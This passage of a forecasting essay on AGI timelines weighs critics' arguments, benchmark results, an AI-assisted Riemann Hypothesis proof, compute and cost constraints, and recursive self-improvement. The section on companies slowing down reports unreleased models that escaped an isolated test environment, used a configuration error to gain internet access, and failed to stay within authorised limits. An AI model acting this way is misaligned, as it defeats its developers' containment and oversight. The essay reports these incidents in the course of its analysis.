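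The researchers then inserted mistakes into the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the model made, and larger models were no less affected. So the problem was worse than LeCun's formula implies. But models trained to reason before answering were unaffected by the earlier mistakes. Without reasoning step by step, DeepSeek-V3 could not do even four additions in one turn, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, did over 100 and GPT-5 did more than 2,100.

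Arbuzov and colleagues object to the formula for a different reason. They cite a finding that only about 9 percent of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context, and argue that the rest become almost impossible to get wrong as the text goes on. A text of 1,000 tokens would then contain about 90 that a model might get wrong, and at 99 percent accuracy on each, it would get them all right 40 percent of the time. But if the share stays at 9 percent, a text of 10,000 tokens contains 900 such tokens, and the chance falls to about 0.01 percent. Their argument therefore depends on the share shrinking in longer texts, which they hypothesize but have not measured directly.

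Long tasks remain a weakness. *LEAD* (2026) reports that accuracy still drops quickly over long sequences of simple steps, and that models need to break such tasks into parts. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) derives exponential decay for a single unbroken run of reasoning. Its theorem assumes a steady loss of information at each step, so it doesn't prove that this loss occurs in real models. The paper also reports that splitting the run into segments suppresses the decay.

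Errors also compound in world models, because a model predicting many steps ahead uses each prediction as the input for the next. According to a bound given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if each step magnifies existing errors by 10 percent, the error after 50 steps can be over 1,000 times that of a single step. One way to limit this is to predict abstract summaries, as LeCun proposes. Language models can limit it by reasoning and checking their work, and METR's time horizons suggest that this works well. The leading models' 50 percent horizon grew from 4 minutes in March 2023 to at least 16 hours three years later, a factor of at least 240. Under LeCun's formula, uncorrected errors per hour of human work must have fallen by about the same factor.

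### Skill at learning new tasks

François Chollet, a French software engineer and AI researcher, thinks most benchmarks measure the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. Developers can train a system to do almost any fixed task well if they have enough examples. A high score may therefore reflect those examples rather than an ability to handle the new situations that people regularly face at work.

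Chollet designed a series of tests, ARC-AGI, that ordinary people can pass without special knowledge. Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. The second version keeps this format but combines several rules. The third, released in March 2026, puts the solver into small game-like environments without instructions, where it has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded to run the tests, publishes the scores.

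| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Mid-2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more compute |
| ARC-AGI-1 | February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Best reasoning models | Below 10% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
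| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard software | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, software with OpenAI's features | 99.9% |

ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on the same day. A model plays a game through software known as a harness, which shows it the state of the game, passes on its moves and determines how much of the earlier play it can still see. Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. The other harness let Astra use features that OpenAI had designed for managing the record of earlier play. That record can become unwieldy in a long game, and a model that loses track of what it has worked out may have to work it out again.

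The lower figure is fairer for comparing models from different companies, but the higher one is a better guide to what someone could do with Astra and OpenAI's software. An intelligence service estimating a rival's abilities should assume that the rival will use the best software it has. Critics can fairly object that the engineers who designed those features deserve part of the credit for the 99.9 percent, although people who take notes still get full credit for their scores.

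AI systems have passed 50 percent on each new ARC-AGI test sooner than on the last. It took about five years for ARC-AGI-1, which came out in 2019, nine months for ARC-AGI-2 and less than six months for ARC-AGI-3. This is strong evidence against the view that present methods can't handle any task of this kind. It is weaker evidence about efficiency, the focus of Chollet's definition, because companies can train their models on thousands of similar games. ARC Prize keeps the test environments private to prevent direct copying, but it cannot prevent this kind of training. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

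### Reliability on unfamiliar problems

Gary Marcus has made a related argument since the 1990s. He trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers but showed them only even ones. The networks failed on odd numbers, although the rule is trivial for a person. He concluded that such networks learn patterns that hold near their training examples, rather than rules they can apply anywhere. More data widens the range of cases they can handle, he argues, but real life keeps producing cases outside it, so systems that are usually right will keep failing in ways their users can't foresee. Marcus proposes combining neural networks with symbolic software, which follows explicit rules.

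Some evidence for this doubt comes from biology. At a forum in Seoul in November 2026, Kim Jae-kyoung, a mathematician at the South Korean university KAIST, described a test in which five well-known AI models had to predict what happens when two genes change at once. Simply adding up the known effects of each change gave better predictions than any of the models, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Scientists weigh what AI really knows at Daesung science forum*. Biological data will never be as plentiful as text on the internet, so Kim's team gives its systems established scientific rules.

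Other evidence is ambiguous. In 2025 researchers at Apple found that reasoning models failed at sufficiently long puzzles, and Marcus welcomed the result as a severe blow to language models. Sinha and colleagues pointed out that the models had followed the right plan for many steps before they failed. They interpret the failures as errors in carrying out a correct rule, which better checking can reduce. The distinction may not matter to a user who needs the right answer, but it matters for forecasting because execution has improved so quickly.

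### Learning on the job

Karpathy's estimate of a decade to AGI rested partly on the observation that people cannot tell a model something and expect it to remember. Training sets the strengths of a model's connections, which normally do not change while people use it. Whatever the model works out during a task exists only in the text it is processing, and is lost when the session ends unless software saves it. Adjusting the connections after each task is difficult because new training tends to damage old skills.

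Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Karpathy, had set out the economic side of the argument in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He compared today's models to a series of saxophone students, each of whom plays once, makes a mistake and leaves. The teacher writes instructions for the next student, who has never played either, but no set of instructions would produce a good player. Patel argued that employees are valuable mainly because they build up knowledge of the job and learn from their failures, so a model that starts afresh each time can't replace them.

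Developers have tried to get around the problem by giving models more text to work with at once, letting them keep notes in files, and releasing new versions every few months. A company could also train one model on the experience of thousands of copies, which no human workforce can do. The gap between Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that good record-keeping helps a great deal within one task, but we can infer little from it about knowledge built up over months, which few tests measure.

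Naam estimates that a project insider might be up to ten times faster than METR's newcomers, and most of that advantage presumably comes from learning on the job. If AI never acquired that ability, and time horizons kept doubling every four months, AI would take about 13 months longer to match the insider than to match the newcomer. By this rough calculation, the inability to learn on the job delays progress but doesn't stop it. The calculation fails wherever the insider knows things that nobody has written down, since a model can't recover those by working longer.

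### Inventing new methods

The boldest objection is that present systems can't produce the ideas needed to replace them. They learn from existing work, so they can combine and refine it, but a new method sometimes needs an idea that existing work doesn't contain. According to IT之家, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind has argued that language models can't make the creative leaps that human geniuses make, and would need simulated physical experience to learn how. Kim compares today's AI to Johannes Kepler, who found that planets move in ellipses but could not explain why. Isaac Newton later explained it with laws that also covered falling apples and the tides.

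If this objection is right, AI that automates AI research could still get stuck at the limits of present methods. People could overcome those limits by inventing better methods, so AGI would still be possible, but AI could not reach it without human help.

Mathematics is a good place to test for originality, because original work is common there and others can check it. Epoch AI's hardest set of problems, FrontierMath Tier 4, consists of research-level questions whose answers a computer can verify. The best score was about 5 percent in July 2025. Epoch AI later found errors in 42 percent of all its FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected version with 43 problems in Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on that tier in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The scores are reliable evidence that AI can answer these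 questions correctly, but people had already solved them.

New theorems are a better test. In September OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reports that mathematicians think the proof appears correct but have not fully vetted it. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Many include a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, and confirming them may take some time, as Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* notes.

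### The Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open question in their field. In August 2026, Howlett explained in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Claude had made significant progress on a related problem but could not prove the hypothesis itself. A hundred days later, on 20 November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had a proof.

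Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code and no readable argument. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement at the top of a file, but not that this statement is the Riemann Hypothesis. So volunteers wrote out the hypothesis in a separate file using only Mathlib's definitions, which experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages so that they were unlikely to share a bug, then accepted the proof.

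Other researchers at Anthropic used Claude to cut the code to about 76,000 lines by 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking that version a day later, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The theorem is now about as certain as software can make it, but his 265-page written account of the ideas still has gaps. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize, and that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard says no human yet fully understands the proof.

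Few people had expected this. A week earlier, forecasters on Metaculus had predicted the proof for 2035, and the month before, the leading mathematician Terence Tao had suggested "maybe 2050", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Alpöge credits both himself and Claude with original ideas. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov had proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, using a technique from calculus that has no direct counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and steered the project towards it. Claude then worked out how long the chain had to be, an answer he expects to astonish other mathematicians, and supplied dozens of other ideas. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he writes that Claude "far outpaced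 me" near the end, and admits that he is not yet expert in the parts it worked out. Lean can check the proof but not who had which idea, and this account comes from an Anthropic employee, a day after the company's shares began trading.

Even on a cautious reading, the result largely refutes the claim that these systems only rearrange what people already know. Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, told AFP in a report carried by Gulf News that he didn't think any human was about to find such a proof. A narrower version of the objection still holds, because a person chose the problem and the direction, and Claude could use software to check each step. Finding a better way to train AI, by contrast, requires running expensive experiments and interpreting unclear results. When models designed evaluations for METR, its staff found none of them useful.

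Marcus emphasises these differences. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but credits much of it to Alpöge's guidance, to Lean and to Mathlib, which at least hundreds of people spent years building. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. He likens the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which led to little else.

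Marcus's point about checking is good, and it fits METR's finding that models do worse where success is hard to define. The chess comparison is less convincing, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general model that also writes software. Marcus describes Lean as a system that solves problems, but its main job here was to reject faulty steps, and something else had to propose the right ones. He also counts the proof's 250,000 pages against it, but Alpöge withdrew that figure the next day, saying it was a joke.

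The proof supports the reply to LeCun that checking can contain errors, because an argument this long could not have survived if errors had simply piled up. It has no bearing on whether a language model understands what happens to a glass when someone knocks it off a table, or whether it can remember what it learned two months earlier.

### What counts as the current path

Pruet and colleagues wrote that experts can reasonably doubt whether some breakthroughs are possible "on the current path". When LeCun called language models doomed in 2023, that path was to train ever larger models to predict text. Since then, developers have added long reasoning before each answer, far more reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and software that lets models use tools and manage their own records. Each addition addresses a complaint that critics had made. Reasoning reduced the build-up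 of errors, and the proof checker Lean is the kind of symbolic software that Marcus had long recommended.

So a sceptic of pure scaling may have been right even though progress continued. The weak returns on GPT-4.5, which was larger but did not reason before answering, fit that view. The AAAI asked its respondents about scaling up "current AI approaches", and it is hard to say today whether Astra would count as one. A critic can classify each successful addition as the breakthrough that was needed, while an optimist can classify it as more of the same, so neither has to admit a mistake.

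How long the next addition takes to arrive matters more to a government. If learning on the job needs a new idea, that idea might take 20 years or might already be in use inside a company. The record since 2024 suggests shorter waits, but it covers only a few additions and omits ideas that researchers have tried without success. Alexandr Wang of Meta thinks little is left to invent. He believes the proof shows that raw intelligence no longer limits models and that other fields need only specialised knowledge and context, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. Karpathy and Patel would answer that models can't yet acquire such knowledge.

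### What would change the critics' minds

LeCun still holds that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. His post of 22 November implies a test that a machine could pass by learning to drive anywhere with about as much practice as a teenager, or that a robot could pass by doing without training what an eight-year-old can. Passing would refute him only if the machine were built around a language model. If AMI Labs passed the test first with a world model, he would be right about the method, and human-level AI might still arrive early. His scepticism about language models is therefore a poor reason to expect human-level AI to arrive late.

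In December 2024, when o3 scored far higher than earlier models on ARC-AGI-1, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can still devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This standard is demanding because a single good new test can show that AI has not met it. But it can be met. If ARC Prize tried for a year or two to build a fourth test of this kind and failed, Chollet would have to concede that AGI had arrived.

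Marcus denies that the Riemann proof means AGI has arrived and still considers AI too untrustworthy for many uses. He has committed to the most specific test of the three, a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. They listed ten tasks, and Marcus loses if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. One is to turn ordinary written proofs into a form that software can verify, which AI may already be able to do. Others include mastering almost any new video game within hours, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, the year the bet ends.

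## Could shortages, cost or deliberate slowdowns break the trend?

A forecaster who thinks present methods can produce human-level AI may still expect progress to slow, because developers have been increasing the inputs faster than they can sustain. The compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold each year, while the computing power of the AI chips sold grows only 2.5-fold. Limits on chips, training time and money could start to matter around 2027, though they would probably slow progress rather than stop it. Companies can also choose to slow down, as two did in 2026 for a few weeks at a time.

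### Money

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, reports that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 percent more performance each year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the cost of the largest run therefore grows each year by a factor of

5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.36

If a training run costs $1 billion today, its successor four years later would cost $127 billion. Epoch AI's direct estimate of the growth in training costs, 3.5-fold a year, gives $150 billion. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the growth of compute, four- to sixfold a year, puts the cost between $52 billion and $263 billion.

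Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), but that would not pay for the $127 billion run. A run two years later would cost $1.4 trillion, while Epoch AI puts the world's capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. If today's run costs $10 billion, the top of the range that Sarma and colleagues report for the next generation, the cost of a single run would pass $1 trillion after four years.

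Revenue has so far grown fast enough to support this. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, faster than the cost of training. But if revenue kept growing at that rate from $30 billion at the end of 2025, it would exceed the output of the American economy within five years. Revenue growth will have to slow too, unless AI makes the economy grow extraordinarily fast.

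### Chips, training time and electricity

The largest training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips because leading companies are buying a larger share of the chips available. Most AI compute still belongs to others, so this can continue for some years. Once the leading companies hold most of the chips, their compute can grow only as fast as production. If production grew 2.5-fold a year, a hundredfold increase in their compute would take five years instead of just under three. Production also depends on parts whose supply is hard to expand quickly. For example, AI chips need very fast memory, and three companies make nearly all of it.

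The length of training runs has also grown, by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. A company that starts a very long run is committed to the chips and methods it started with, and a competitor that starts later with better ones may finish first. On current trends, the longest runs will reach nine months around 2027 (90 percent interval 2025 to 2029). Without further growth in training time, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once, but they would reach the limit on chips sooner.

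The largest data centres now draw close to a gigawatt of electricity, enough for roughly a million American homes, and a company can build one in about two years. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has as much computing capacity as 1.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of comparison. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. The capacity of the largest site would then have grown about 2.2-fold a year, well below the trend in training compute. Companies can train one model across several sites, but this is harder. Local opposition may also delay construction. In *Forecasting Factors That Will Either Hinder Or Accelerate AI Progress* (2026), Christopher Gettel counts public resistance among the main obstacles to AI progress.

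Existing data centers still leave some room for growth in training compute. If Colossus 2 ran for nine months at 40 percent of its chips' peak speed, it could perform about 1.4 × 10^28 operations. That is almost 30 times the roughly 5 × 10^26 used for Grok 4, a 2025 model whose training run was the largest known to Epoch AI by July 2026. At the usual rate, growth of that size takes two years, although newer models with undisclosed training compute have probably used up part of this room. Epoch AI thinks the trends in compute and power can continue through 2030, but its own findings on chip supply and training time make slower growth before then at least as likely.

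### Text

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that developers would run out of good human-written text between 2026 and 2032. They put the stock at about 300 trillion tokens, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI. That is at least ten times what LeCun says a large model trains on, partly because their estimate allows for training on the same text several times.

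A common rule is to increase a model's size and its training data by the same factor. Compute is roughly proportional to size multiplied by data, so a fivefold increase in compute each year requires about 2.2 (√5) times as much text each year. At that rate, a developer who starts with 30 trillion tokens would need 300 trillion in just under three years.

Developers can add video and other media to their training data, or use synthetic data, which AI models produce. A model trained carelessly on synthetic data may learn other models' mistakes. Synthetic data therefore works best in fields such as mathematics and programming, where software can discard wrong answers.

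OpenAI's latest figures show little sign that a shortage of text is holding back pre-training. The company measured how well its models predict unfamiliar text after pre-training alone. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, but has improved greatly since GPT-5.3. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI scaling, suspects that this pattern comes from how OpenAI measured the scores. OpenAI admits it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

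### Ord's case for a slowdown

Ord argues that most of the recent gains came from letting models reason for longer and from reinforcement learning, and that both will become expensive. A company pays for pre-training once, but it pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. Ord suggests that as agents become able to do longer tasks, the cost per task may be rising even faster than the length. He also estimates that developers have to increase reinforcement learning tenfold to get the same benefit as roughly tripling the amount of reasoning.

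Reinforcement learning gets expensive as developers scale it up. Suppose pre-training takes 1 unit of compute and reinforcement learning takes 0.1. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 1.1 units to 2, which is less than double. The next tenfold increase raises it from 2 to 11.

In February 2026, Ord wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that about one cheap tenfold increase remained, and that companies could probably afford one expensive increase after that. He therefore expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+" but not much in 2026. He also noted that reinforcement learning improves only some abilities, mainly those whose results a computer can check.

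OpenAI's figures support his point about cost. In October, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at the prices it charges customers, 62 percent more than in September. That would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. But the researchers seem to value the agents highly. When OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute.

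The price of using an existing AI capability also tends to fall. The Longterm Wiki reports that the price of using models through developers' software interfaces fell tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. A task that is too expensive for most users today may be affordable in two years. High running costs therefore delay widespread use of a capability more than they delay its first use by a well-funded buyer such as an intelligence service.

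Nobody can yet say whether Ord is right about 2027. Progress in 2026 did not slow noticeably, and METR concluded that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's recent acceleration. The Indian Express reports that METR also saw no significant bottleneck ahead. But Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version, as Mowshowitz notes, so outsiders cannot check that conclusion.

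### How much better methods could make up

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that AI would keep improving even if investment stopped growing as a share of the economy. Better methods make a given amount of compute about three times as effective each year, and better hardware contributes another factor of 1.4. Together they multiply effective compute by 4.2 each year, or tenfold every 1.6 years.

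Growth in effective compute would still slow markedly if spending levelled off. When compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or tenfold every ten months. Without growth in spending, the same tenfold increase would take almost twice as long. Forecasters who extend recent trends in test scores would then give dates that are too early, even if present methods kept working.

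Estimates of how fast methods improve differ widely. Cotra assumed 1.3-fold a year in 2020, the reply to Ord uses threefold, and Epoch AI's comparison of benchmarks gives about sixfold. Over four years, threefold annual improvement multiplies the effect of compute by 81, and sixfold by about 1,300. If compute grew fivefold a year, developers would need 2.7 years of additional growth to match the first gain and 4.5 years to match the second.

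Part of the difference comes from what researchers measure. Some look only at how efficiently models learn to predict text, while others compare final test scores, which include the gains from reinforcement learning and reasoning. Better methods may depend on compute, because researchers usually need to run experiments to find them. If so, a chip shortage would slow both the growth of compute and the discovery of better methods.

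### Companies that chose to wait

OpenAI slowed its training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment, as Alex Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). In September another research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It resumed about a month later, on 23 October, with tighter security and no internet access during training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

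Anthropic has announced a delay too. On 30 November its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits its developers' intentions) and protect it better against theft, and that no incident had caused the delay. Smaller research projects continue, which will make up some of the lost time. UA.News reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if security isn't good enough by January.

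Anthropic told investors in October that it was delaying a model by more than a month. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders cannot verify the original schedule. The article is scathing about the company's motives but accepts that some delay occurred, since a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

A six-week delay has little effect on long-range forecasts. If time horizons double every four months, it sets progress back by about a third of a doubling. But Amodei calls it "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length could change which company is ahead.

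Amodei's proposals for legislation could have a larger effect. One would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three internal models between July and October, roughly six weeks apart. If developing each model had required using the previous one, the wait would have made those intervals two to three times as long. The real effect would be smaller because companies could keep using older models during the wait.

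These proposals were not law in early December. Congress had done little about AI, and President Trump had dismissed calls for regulation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that to change when Democrats take control of both houses in January, though the White House may resist. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people and would loosen them as safety improves. They did not describe an immediate pause, and two days later OpenAI announced wider access to its Astra models.

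Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI. Common Dreams reports that Amodei considers even a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A slowdown in the United States alone could use up that lead within a year, so a longer one would probably require an agreement with China.

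### Forecasts that leave choice out

Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". AI Impacts likewise told its survey respondents to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science. Forecasters make such assumptions because test scores and compute trends are evidence about what developers can do, not about what Congress will permit. They may also want their forecasts to influence what governments decide. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, then an international agreement. If governments took that advice, a superhuman AI researcher might not appear in 2027, but that would not make the forecast wrong.

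To get a plain forecast from a conditional one, a reader has to add a judgement about politics. Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 60 percent without a slowdown and 10 percent with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 30 percent. The overall chance is

0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.45

Someone could therefore think the milestone is likely if nobody holds back, but still doubt it will arrive that year. What counts as "substantial" also matters. Anthropic's six weeks probably don't qualify, but a law that added two or three months to every generation of models might.

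Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters give separate estimates for different investment, strategic and diplomatic scenarios. A government could then see how much its own decisions might change the date.

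## Will AI speed up its own development?

AI is already speeding up its own development at some leading companies, but nobody knows by how much. In November 2026 METR, which had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason. If AI's help keeps growing, it could make up for slower growth in money, chips and training time. A doubled pace would turn into an intelligence explosion only if each improvement made the next one come sooner. That requires better AI to add to research faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find.

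### How the loop works

Suppose a company uses its best model to write code, set up experiments and look for faults in training runs. Its researchers can then test more ideas each month and find better training methods sooner, which makes the next model more capable. That model may also need less compute for the same work, so the company can run more copies on the chips it has. The company uses those copies for research, and the model after that arrives even sooner.

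This could happen quickly because it mostly involves software. A chip factory takes years to build, but a company can use a better training method as soon as someone finds it.

In an intelligence explosion, each new model would add enough extra research to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. If AI instead doubled researchers' output once and then stopped getting more useful, progress would be faster for a while, then slow again as the easy ideas ran out.

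### A model of the dispute

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss whether this feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. Economists often study such questions with a formula for technological progress in general. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, and let *E* be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

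growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

The constant *c* sets the starting pace. λ (lambda) measures how much adding effort helps, and is usually below 1 because doubling a laboratory's researchers leaves more of them trying the same idea or waiting for the same chips. β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

If β is 0.5 and the research staff stays the same size, each doubling of software quality takes about 1.41 times (2^0.5) as long as the one before. Companies then have to keep adding effort to maintain a steady pace.

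Now suppose that AI does all the research and supplies effort in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller, even though AI is doing all the work in both cases. Each doubling takes 7 percent less time than the one before if λ is 0.6, and 11 percent more if λ is 0.35.

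The table shows how long it would take software to become about 1,000 times as good, which is ten doublings. It starts from the estimate that better methods make compute three times as effective each year, or twice as effective every 7.6 months.

| λ, with β = 0.5 | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7% shorter | 4.7 years |
| 0.5 | The same | 6.3 years |
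| 0.35 | 11% longer | 10.5 years |

Progress that takes almost five years is hardly an explosion. A much faster result would require either a larger gap between λ and β or a jump in effort at the start. Such a jump is plausible, because a company whose AI can replace its researchers may be able to run far more copies of it than it ever had staff. If effort rose thirtyfold at once, the pace would rise by a factor of 30^λ. Ten doublings would then take about seven months with λ at 0.6, and a little over three years with λ at 0.35. So even a loop too weak to sustain itself could produce six years of progress in a little over three.

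Researchers can't easily measure λ and β because AI companies have increased their staff and their compute at the same time, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The formula also assumes that software can keep improving forever on a fixed stock of chips, but there is presumably a limit to how much it can improve.

### The bottleneck objection

The formula treats research effort as one quantity, but research combines several kinds of work, and AI may speed up only some of them. If AI can't speed up a share *s* of the work but does the rest *k* times as fast, then

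total gain = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

The work that AI can't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can go, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose AI can't speed up a fifth of the work. Doing the rest ten times as fast makes the whole job 3.6 times as fast, and doing it a hundred times as fast makes the whole job 4.8 times as fast. The total gain never exceeds five times, because the remaining fifth still takes as long as before.

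Compute for experiments may be that fifth. To learn whether a training method works, researchers usually have to train a model with it. A thousand AI researchers might suggest a thousand methods in a morning, but a company with enough chips to test ten at a time would have to delay the rest. Small tests need few chips, but some methods that work on small models fail on large ones. A large test can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and more capable researchers wouldn't make those chips run faster.

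People who expect an explosion reply that researchers could get much more out of the chips they have. AI with good research taste would choose more informative experiments. It could also find bugs before a run starts, stop failing runs early, and use several small tests to predict the result of a large one. Better methods also let the same chips run more experiments, because a model of a given ability takes less compute to train. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because developers want to know how a method works on their largest models, which keep getting larger.

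A fivefold limit would still allow very fast progress. Ten doublings that would take 6.3 years at a constant pace would take about 15 months at five times that pace. But the limit depends heavily on how much of the work AI can't speed up. If that share is half, the limit is twofold, which is roughly the speedup METR thinks Anthropic has already reached.

### What outsiders can measure

METR's randomised trial of early 2025 found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. It is the most independent evidence on whether AI speeds up technical work, because it didn't rely on a company's data. But it is now mainly of historical interest, since the tools have improved and METR's later study found that they made programmers faster. According to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, the programmers in the first trial chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and estimated how long each would take.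 METR then decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster.

The trial remains a good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI helps them. METR's *Featured Research* page also summarises a survey of 349 technical workers about the AI tools of early 2026. The median worker reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, but METR warns there are reasons to doubt a gain that large.

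Public test scores avoid this problem but don't show what caused an acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to the history of four measures of AI capability, then checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. Their development is enough to explain the faster progress without any feedback loop.

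The same difficulty arose in the spring of 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview scored well above Anthropic's previous trend. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, offered several explanations. Anthropic might have caught up after lagging behind, or it might have trained an unusually large model, since Mythos cost about five times as much as its predecessor. Models might also have been learning general skills that help with many kinds of long task. Todd did not think AI was making Anthropic's researchers three times as fast. Testing these explanations properly would require data that only Anthropic had.

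### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR got much of that data between 12 August and 29 October. Anthropic let METR's staff see test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and how efficiently the company used it, staff numbers, counts of code, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied its models for free.

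METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. The assessment's main measurement was a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which implies about two years of progress in one.

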